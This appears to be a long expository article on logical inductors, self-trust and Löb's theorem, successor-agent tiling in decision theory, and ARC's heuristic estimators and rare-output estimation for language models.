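The weights also limit what the firm can lose. Each trader's budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on have relative weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so before the trader's own weight is applied, it can lose at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = $2. The traders' own weights, also 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, add up to 1, so the firm can never be down by more than $2 in any plausible world.

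If any member's net worth grows without limit, the firm's does too. Suppose trader 10 with a $5 budget reaches a net worth of $1 million in some plausible world. Its share of the firm's holdings is then worth about $30, and the other members together can have lost at most $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too, and the algorithm only has to prevent TradingFirm from exploiting it.

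### Finding prices that leave no profit

MarketMaker receives TradingFirm's strategy for the day before setting any prices, so it does not have to predict the firm's order. The strategy is a formula that gives the order at every possible set of prices, and MarketMaker searches for prices at which that order cannot make money.

This is easy with only one sentence, and *Defensive Forecasting* proves it in three lines. If the firm's order is zero at some price, that price works. If the firm would buy at every price from 0 to 1, a price of 1 works, since nobody profits from paying $1 for something worth at most $1. If it would sell at every price, a price of 0 works. One of these cases must apply because the firm's order varies continuously with the price. Vovk and colleagues used this to show that a forecaster can stop any continuous betting strategy from gaining, whatever happens.

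With many sentences, the firm's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker must set all the prices together. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* contains a many-dimensional version of the forecasting result. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the firm trades m sentences, a set of prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, with each dimension running from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous rule for moving points within such a cube leaves at least one point where it was.

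The rule in the proof adjusts each price by the firm's demand:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy,

with any result above 1 reduced to 1 and any result below 0 raised to 0. It is odd to add a number of shares to a price, as the paper acknowledges, but the rule is continuous, so some set of prices stays where it is. At those prices, each sentence is in one of three situations:

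- The firm trades no shares of it.
- The firm buys shares of it, but the price is already $1.
- The firm sells shares of it, but the price is already $0.

Otherwise the rule would have moved the price. The firm cannot profit in any of these cases, in any world.

The exact prices may be irrational numbers, which the program can't write down. MarketMaker therefore goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world (about a tenth of a cent on day 10). Each check is finite because an order for m sentences has at most 2^m outcomes. The search always ends because rational prices close enough to the exact ones keep the firm's gain within this limit.

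### A market in one sentence

Suppose the market has one sentence, with price p, and two traders, each on a budget of $1. Trader one wants to buy 0.9 − p shares, so it buys when the price is below 90 cents and sells when it is above. Trader two wants to buy 0.3 − p shares. TradingFirm gives their orders weights of 1/4 and 1/8, so its own order is

(0.9 − p)/4 + (0.3 − p)/8.

At a price of 0.5 this comes to 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 shares. The firm is buying, so the adjustment rule raises the price to 0.575. The order is zero when 2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.7.

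At 70 cents, trader one's order is to buy 0.2 shares, which its weight reduces to 0.05. Trader two's order is to sell 0.4 shares, which its weight also reduces to 0.05. The weighted orders cancel, so in effect trader two sells to trader one, and MarketMaker neither gains nor loses. If the sentence is true, trader two pays trader one 1.5 cents, and if it is false, trader one pays trader two 3.5 cents. The slides from August 2016 describe the algorithm this way, with traders that mostly trade with each other and get little of the market's money.

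The price of 0.7 is an average of the values implied by the two traders' orders, with trader one's counted twice, and it changes as budgets run out. Suppose the traders place the same orders for a new sentence every day, and each sentence turns out by the next day to be a theorem. Before weighting, trader two sells 0.4 shares at 70 cents and has to pay $1 on each, so it loses 12 cents a day. After eight days it has lost 96 cents. On the ninth day Budgeter limits its possible loss to the remaining 4 cents, and the market clears at 80 cents, where trader two can sell no more than 0.2 shares. From the tenth day Budgeter excludes it, and the price is 90 cents, the value trader one's orders implied from the start. In the full algorithm, versions of trader two with larger budgets would keep trading for longer, but with smaller weights.

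### Why no trader wins

On day 1 TradingFirm gains at most 50 cents in any world, on day 2 at most 25 cents, on day 3 at most 12.5 cents, and so on. By day n its total gain is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ,

which is less than $1. This holds in every world, whatever the deductive process publishes. The firm's net worth therefore has an upper limit, and the firm does not exploit the market.

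Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the market, and that it is number k on the list. It misses the first k − 1 days, but this changes its net worth by only a finite amount. With a large enough budget b it would still exploit the market, so its net worth would have no upper limit. The firm's net worth would be at least the trader's net worth times the fixed weight 2^(−k−b), minus $2 for the other members' losses. It would therefore have no upper limit either, which contradicts the limit of $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and the prices form a logical inductor.

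*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* uses the same argument for its rival framework. A trader that could beat the market would come to dominate the combined trader, but the prices are set so that the combined trader cannot win.

The proof also limits how much each trader can be worth. Since the firm never gains as much as $1 and its other members together never lose more than $2, trader k with a budget of b dollars can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $5 budget, the limit is $98,304 for trader 10 and about 10³² dollars for trader 100. The proof therefore allows mispricing that trader 100 can exploit to persist for an extremely long time.

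## Self-trust, decisions and the successor problem after 2016

Arithmetic can describe any program, including the one that sets a logical inductor's prices. Traders in its market can therefore buy and sell shares in sentences about those prices, such as "A share in Goldbach's conjecture will cost more than 70 cents on day 100". An agent needs sensible beliefs about such sentences before it can judge its own later reasoning or a successor's.

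### What the market believes about its own prices

The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers infinite sequences of such sentences. It guarantees nothing about any single one, because the market's prices may not yet reflect how that sentence relates to them. Suppose a fast program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and let ψₙ be the claim "the price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents on day n". As n grows, the price of ψₙ on day n approaches $1 on days when the price of φₙ is inside that range by at least a small margin, and $0 on days when it is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as n grows.

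Under the 2013 reflection principle, an ideal reasoner is completely certain of true statements like ψₙ, but no program can compute its probabilities. A logical inductor is computable, but it becomes only nearly certain of these statements, and only after learning the pattern.

The theorem on paradox resistance gives the price of sentences that, like χ, are true only if their price is low. Let χₙ be the sentence "On day n, this sentence costs less than 80 cents". As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents. It ends up very slightly above or below that figure, and anyone with enough computing power can find out afterwards which, but efficient traders cannot tell on the day. If they thought "below" was more than 80% likely, they would value a share at more than 80 cents and buy until the price rose. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ also keeps returning arbitrarily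 close to 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If the person is confident that the claim is true, they have a reason to lower their probability, and if they doubt it, they have a reason to raise it. Their probability ends up so close to 80% that they cannot guess what the scanner will show.

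### Trusting PA up to any given length

A logical inductor that reasons from PA also learns to rely on PA. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, because one could prove it by checking every proof in a finite list and finding no contradiction. No computer could finish that check for a large f(n), but a fast program can list the sentences, and a logical inductor learns to give high prices to theorems that can be listed this way.

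The same holds for stronger theories, so an inductor built on PA also comes to assign high probability to there being no proof, of any given length, of a contradiction in set theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these results would mean little alone, because a rule that presumes every theory consistent until someone finds a contradiction would also satisfy them. Unlike that rule, a logical inductor can assign high probability to a theory's inconsistency before anyone finds the contradiction. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

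The inductor still never becomes certain that PA is consistent, a claim about proofs of every length that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Conditioning a logical inductor on any axiom consistent with its theory gives a logical inductor for the extended theory. "PA is inconsistent" is such an axiom, and the inductor could not condition on it if it had already ruled it out.

### Trusting later beliefs

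A Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer already believes it today. A logical inductor has a similar property, even though it changes its prices by computing as well as by observing. Its price for a sentence on day n approaches its current expectation of the sentence's price on a later day. The later day can be n², 2ⁿ or far later still, as long as a program can compute it quickly enough.

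The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, it states that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, this means "Given that I will later assign φ a probability above p, I now assign it at least about p." Suppose an inductor currently gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that opening a certain gate will keep a reservoir from overflowing. Conditional on giving this claim more than 0.95 next year, it already gives it at least about 0.95. It can do this without access to next year's reasoning.

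The exact theorem uses multiplication in place of the conditional. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the later price of φ exceeds p, and count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

E_now(φ × w) ≳ p × E_now(w),

where the sign ≳ allows an error that vanishes as n grows. Dividing both sides by E_now(w) gives the rough version, but it also magnifies the error. With an error of 0.01, a threshold of 0.95 and an expected weight of one half, the guarantee is 0.93. With an expected weight of 0.02 it falls to 0.45. The theorem therefore guarantees little about later convictions that the inductor considers very unlikely.

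The weight w is zero if the later price is p or less, and rises steadily to 1 over a narrow band above p. This soft threshold is necessary because of sentences such as "On day f(n), this sentence will cost less than 50 cents", where f(n) is the later day. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require a belief of at least 0.5 in this sentence, given that its later price is 50 cents or more. But the sentence is false under that condition, so the right belief is zero and the theorem would be false.

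With the soft threshold, a later price only just above 50 cents has almost no weight, so the case where p is 0.5 causes no problem. When p is 0.49, the later price is almost sure to exceed it. Conditioning on this gives no information about which side of 50 cents the price will fall on, so the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5, as the theorem requires. The inductor can thus predict that its later self will be wrong about a paradox in some precisely described cases, while still relying on its later self elsewhere.

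### Which premise of Löb's theorem goes

By Löb's theorem, if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. An agent that acts only on proofs needed this premise for every action it might let a successor take. A logical inductor never adopts the premise. It replaces the strict implication with an estimate, which allows for the possibility that it will later believe φ and be wrong. It also replaces the yes-or-no condition that φ is provable with one that holds to a degree.

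Adapting a standard proof of Löb's theorem shows the difference. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Replacing provability with a price, and φ with 0 = 1, gives "If this sentence costs 90 cents or more today, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to "This sentence costs less than 90 cents today". Its price approaches 90 cents, and the market does not come to assign a high probability to 0 = 1.

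By giving up certainty, the inductor can trust its future self in a way that the proof-seeking agent could not. Its later prices come from the same program run for longer, so the reasoner it trusts is as strong as itself. That later reasoner can trust a still later one in the same way, and none of them has to use a weaker theory than the one before.

This trust does not require certainty that PA is consistent, because the market computes its price on any given day in a finite number of steps. A commenter on Garrabrant (2016), *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, sketched a proof that supposing PA is consistent makes no difference, in the limit, to the inductor's expectation of its price on any later day that a program can name.

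Consistency does matter in the long run. If PA is consistent, the price of every sentence converges to a fixed value. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor over PA could trust these limiting prices too. PA would have to prove that every sentence's price converges, and the current price would have to approach the expected limiting price. PA cannot prove convergence for the usual algorithm, because the proof assumes that PA is consistent.

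The obvious repair is to add an instruction that sets all prices to zero forever if a contradiction turns up. The program never carries out this instruction, but it lets PA prove that prices settle in either case. However, the expected final price of a simple tautology must then account for the possibility that PA is inconsistent and the final price is zero. If "PA is consistent" has a price of 70 cents, the tautology's expected final price is also 70 cents, even though its price today is close to $1. A commenter proposed a program that responds to a contradiction by switching to some other consistent set of sentences, but then found an error in the proof and concluded that this construction was probably broken too.

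### From beliefs to actions

In the dam example, agent A is considering handing control of the dam to B. If B runs A's own market for longer, A has good reason to rely on B's probabilities. But A also has to expect that B will choose well, and a logical inductor doesn't make choices. It doesn't even choose which questions to work on, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that nobody can direct their algorithm to focus on a particular one, such as Goldbach's conjecture or a question that a decision depends on.

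"Logical Induction" also lists reasoning from impossible suppositions as an open problem. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, the supposition became a contradiction, and in formal logic everything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. The mathematician's answer is still better than that one. A logical inductor may give reasonable answers to such questions while the proof is far off, but no theorem guarantees this, because the probability it assigns to the supposition goes to zero in the limit.

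An agent has to make suppositions of this kind to choose an action. A deterministic program with three available actions will output only one of them, so supposing it outputs either of the others contradicts a fact of arithmetic. The agent still has to compare what would happen in all three cases.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it already knows that it won't take the ten, the conditional probability of anything given that it takes the ten is 0/0.

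Relying on proof makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent searches for proofs of what each choice would pay, takes the five if it proves that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
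3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can prove this by following the same steps.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten pays nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects it. More time to think does not help, because it lets the agent find the proof.

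Reflective probabilities have a similar problem. In the online discussion of the 2013 draft, Gary Drescher considered a sentence G that is true if and only if its own probability is below 0.1, so that a reflective reasoner gives it probability 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Option B pays $5. A's expected payoff appears to be $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. It then gives choosing A probability zero, so neither coherence nor reflection restricts its beliefs conditional on choosing A. It may believe that G would almost certainly be true if it chose A, which makes A look nearly worthless and B look like the right choice.

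Fallenstein had run into similar cases and saw no simple fix. Requiring the agent's beliefs to obey the reflection principle even on the assumption that it chooses A would not solve the problem, because B would still look better under that assumption, and an agent that chooses whatever looks better would not have chosen A.

An agent can also fail in this way if it uses a logical inductor to estimate each bill's conditional expected value and takes the bill with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the ten would pay nothing, through contracts that are void unless the agent takes it. The ten then looks worthless, so the agent takes the five and the trader gets its stake back. The trader can do this every day without losing money, so the agent may take the five forever. The prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because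 no trader can profit from correcting a belief about something that never happens.

Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random would expose the false belief, but some actions are disastrous even if tried once, and replacing oneself with an untested successor may be among them. Random trials can also mislead the agent, because trying an action at random differs from choosing it. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that the market gives to its taking the five. An agent that settles on the five gets about $105, and one that settles on the ten gets about $10. But the market cannot foresee the random trials, so its probability is the same whichever bill the agent tries. The ten is therefore worth $5 more in the trials, and the agent learns to take it and loses nearly all of the $100.

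### Judging hypotheses by the promises they keep

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Garrabrant with showing that choosing actions by expected value fails when the expectations come from a logical inductor, and they agree with him that a rational agent should not have to randomise. In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory avoids questions about actions not taken by leaving the rewards of the other options undefined.

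The agent consults a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for it. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

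This solves the basic five-and-ten problem. Let the ten be worth 1 and the five 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate at least 1. Since it may not overestimate, it must receive 1 on average, which requires taking the ten on all but a vanishing share of occasions. In the market version, a trader could push down the estimated value of the ten without risk. Here a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends, and it must keep them to avoid being rejected.

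Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is permanently shut out. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which makes the agent's average overestimate shrink to zero too. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.

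The theory also covers decisions whose rewards depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option cannot exist in this case, because knowing its choice would make it choose differently. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to pick the first option. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can just as well learn almost any other outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself.

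The theory has two serious drawbacks for an agent considering a successor. It covers only the reward for the present decision, whereas the benefit or harm of building a successor comes later. Also, one test can lower a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so the agent can reject a hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards only by testing it infinitely often. Such repeated testing is reasonable for bets on the digits of π, but not for handing control of a dam to a successor.

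### Tiling without proofs

Sam Eisenstat obtained a limited tiling result for agents that use a logical inductor. Such an agent comes to expect that its own choices over the next few steps will do at least as well as those of any fast program that fixes its actions in advance. The number of steps must stay constant because, even if the error at each step shrinks to zero, the total error over a growing number of steps may not. The agent must also be able to work out the program's actions beforehand, which excludes any successor as capable as itself. The result assumes a formula that gives the value of every possible series of actions, so it presupposes an answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently.

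In 2025, Demski and colleagues started from a different account of choice. They say an agent trusts a later agent if it would not prefer to modify that later agent, given the chance. They apply this definition to an AI and its later versions, to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI that ought to let people correct it.

Many ordinary ways of deciding fail this test, as the counterfactual mugging problem shows. A being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $10. On tails it pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses, since paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its design does not tile. Under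 updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every plan in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to, then behaves as the rewired robot would have. Both plans have the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself.

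They find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes a single enormous decision and has no later decision to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already asked for more in 2013 with their "Vingean principle", under which a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do.

Dai's earlier version comes closer, since the agent chooses each action when it needs it. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and would do better to rewrite itself.

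Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only under much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must know its own decision rule and expect no coordination failures. It must also value "whatever action my rule selects" at least as highly as the best action itself. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent no longer has to predict its successor's actions, but it must not underestimate their quality. The proof therefore assumes much of what a theory of trust was supposed to explain.

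A logical inductor might supply realistic estimates in place of that assumption, but it does not fit updateless decision theory well. The theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. The theory also needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe. For a reasoner that learns by thinking, an observation includes its whole belief state, and a sentence describing that state is far longer than any the market has priced so far. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification that extends the market's probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification, with some further conditions, would yield a better tiling theorem, which they expect to be "still woefully unrealistic".

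### Where the work went

Demski has lost interest in getting around Löb's theorem within proof-based agents. He thinks probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of a whole system is a better aim than proving every action safe. When he looked for collaborators for a January to April 2025 project, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it.

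By then MIRI was focused on stopping AI development. In issue 421 of *Import AI*, his newsletter about AI research, Clark describes a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools needed to slow or halt AI progress. The paper came out shortly before MIRI's leaders published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Demski, who worked on embedded agency and bounded inductive rationality at MIRI, has continued his research at an organisation called AFFINE, according to the profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He is studying when a logical inductor that represents human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another that represents the progress of AI. The self-trust theorem does not answer this question, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later prices. According to a later MATS listing, Demski hopes the research will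 eventually produce advice for engineers who build systems such as large language models, and he is already trying to guess what that advice would be.

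## Heuristic arguments: estimates in place of proofs about neural networks

A logical inductor learns which patterns of reasoning to rely on from proofs as they arrive, but its guarantees do not cover the probability it assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day. Someone about to deploy a neural network needs to answer a particular question, such as how often it will do something catastrophic. A proof is usually out of reach because the network's inner workings come from training rather than design. Paul Christiano, who proposed the probabilistic logic of 2013, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for an alternative to proof. Its researchers want to reason step by step from a network's weights to an estimate, and to revise the estimate if someone notices a consideration they had missed.

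*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the programme. Its central rule, the presumption of independence, is that if we know nothing about how two events are related, we should estimate the probability of both by multiplying their individual probabilities. The presumption lapses once someone finds a connection.

### Twin primes and a 30% correction

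The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and therefore about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases. Treating the pairs as independent of one another then gives the conjecture probability 1.

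But x and x + 2 are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. For two unrelated numbers, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The estimate therefore needs a factor of 3/4 for 3, and similarly 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying in the factor for each prime takes the total correction from 2 to 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and it settles at about 1.32. The revised estimate is roughly 30% higher than the original and seems to agree with actual counts.

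The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that someone will later notice a connection that changes the whole estimate.

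Mathematicians have long relied on such arguments, and proofs have later confirmed some of them. The Cohen–Lenstra heuristics of the 1980s concern class groups, finite structures that measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in a given number system. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra treated the class group as a random draw in which groups with many symmetries are rarer, although nothing about a class group is random. For one common family of number systems, this predicts that the size of the class group is a multiple of 3 about 44% of the time. The general conjecture remains open, but Google DeepMind has proved one case, as Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. A team of AI agents found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

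The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses a simpler example. Every whole number has either an even or an odd number of prime factors, and one can presume that the two kinds occur like independent coin flips. Among the first N numbers, the surplus of one kind over the other should then grow hardly faster than √N. The post describes this independence as unproven and links it to the Riemann hypothesis. The √N prediction is equivalent to that hypothesis, so the proof Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 confirmed the prediction, though not full independence.

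### What an estimator should satisfy

A proof checker gives a verdict only when it receives a complete proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives a number, which they call a heuristic estimator. Its input is a quantity together with a set of arguments, and its output is a best guess in light of them. It has to accept several arguments at once because a new one may undermine an old one, as divisibility by 2 does for consecutive primes. They list six properties that it should have:

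- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimates add up, so the estimate for X + Y is the estimate for X plus the estimate for Y.
- It respects proofs. Once it has received a proof that a quantity is at least 0, no further argument can make its estimate negative.
- Irrelevant arguments leave its estimates unchanged.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
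- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate for X times Y is the product of its estimates for each.

Even the second property rules out some natural methods. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the proven range. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must add up to 1. The midpoint method gives 1/2 for each, for a total of 2, while the presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each, for the correct total of 1.

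Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracks the most important correlations through a calculation and treats the others as zero, which can produce impossible answers. For example, suppose five quantities, y₁ to y₅, each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with their neighbours. If the estimator treats all other covariances as zero, it calculates the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ as 5 − 4 × 2 × 0.9 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. Quantities so strongly correlated with their neighbours are probably also correlated with those further away. Guessing a covariance of 0.81 for pairs two apart, 0.729 for pairs three apart and so on raises the estimate to about 1. Nobody knew an efficient way to estimate missing covariances in general.

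Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse, so the list does not require every argument to improve it. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, so that the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, and letting an opponent reply does not always help. Suppose a long sum has twice as many −1s as +2s, so that its total is 0, and each argument reveals one term. The side arguing for a high total can raise the estimate by 2 with each argument, while its opponent can lower it by only 1.

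These properties differ in purpose from the logical induction criterion, which applies to an endless sequence of prices and does not specify how one argument should change one price. According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical induction method would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above, though it would eventually learn to rely on such arguments if they kept predicting well. A heuristic estimator should take the argument into account immediately, but it need not be calibrated. Christiano and colleagues add that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might also become a good estimator. They want to write down the rules such a network would have learned.

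The paper also briefly discusses the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an estimator is told that a convincing argument for some claim exists, but isn't shown the argument. It could raise its probability for the claim without accepting the general rule "if such an argument exists, the claim is true". Löb's theorem concerns rules of that form, so it does not obviously stop the estimator from trusting its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues present this as speculation, since nobody has such an estimator to test.

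*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A logical inductor has a similar property in the limit, because its price for a sentence approaches its expectation of the later price. The requirement has proved hard to state formally for heuristic estimators. According to *Research update*, a summary of the same work, one natural formal version ran into obstacles even with a small, simple set of arguments, so the researchers rejected it and left the question open.

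### Outputs that a language model almost never produces

The usual way to measure how often a network fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. With 10,000 runs, this method cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero. Such rare failures matter because a deployed system may handle far more inputs than its developers tested, and attackers look for inputs that cause failures.

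Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating such rates. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

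Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that make the token likely and then gives them less weight to compensate. An input sampled 1,000 times as often as normal counts for a thousandth as much. One version adjusted the frequency of each input token separately, while the other took a random walk through whole inputs and so could account for interactions between tokens.

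A third method applied the presumption of independence. It recorded the network's internal activations just before the output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain some very rare outputs. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

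Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the measure punishes false reassurance more heavily.

Both forms of importance sampling did better than the independence method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on giving the same answer for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

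The independence method thus beat ordinary sampling but lost to methods that search for examples. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it partly because searching sometimes cannot work. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton's other reason was that training a network to lower an estimate that needs no examples could be a new way to make failures rarer. Training it to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

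The experiment was very unlike the failures that worry safety researchers. Its inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and each "failure" was a single token that a developer could block. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task with a new method that works on a network's activations instead of its input text.

### Coincidences and the contest with sampling

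The programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on the idea that surprising facts have reasons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed this as a principle of mathematics. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits so that different inputs always give different outputs.

Suppose a circuit works on strings of 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. In a random circuit, this would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so, which is already about a thousand for n = 10.

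The conjecture is that some fast program can check explanations of this property. Every circuit that has the property must have a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts, and for 99% of random circuits the program must accept no explanation. This is a weaker requirement than proof, because the program may wrongly accept an explanation for a few circuits that lack the property.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more measurable goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle is that if one can estimate an average by running a network on random inputs, one can estimate it at least as accurately, with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the network's structure. The estimator may use an explanation of that structure about as long as the list of the network's weights, and humans need not be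 able to read the explanation.

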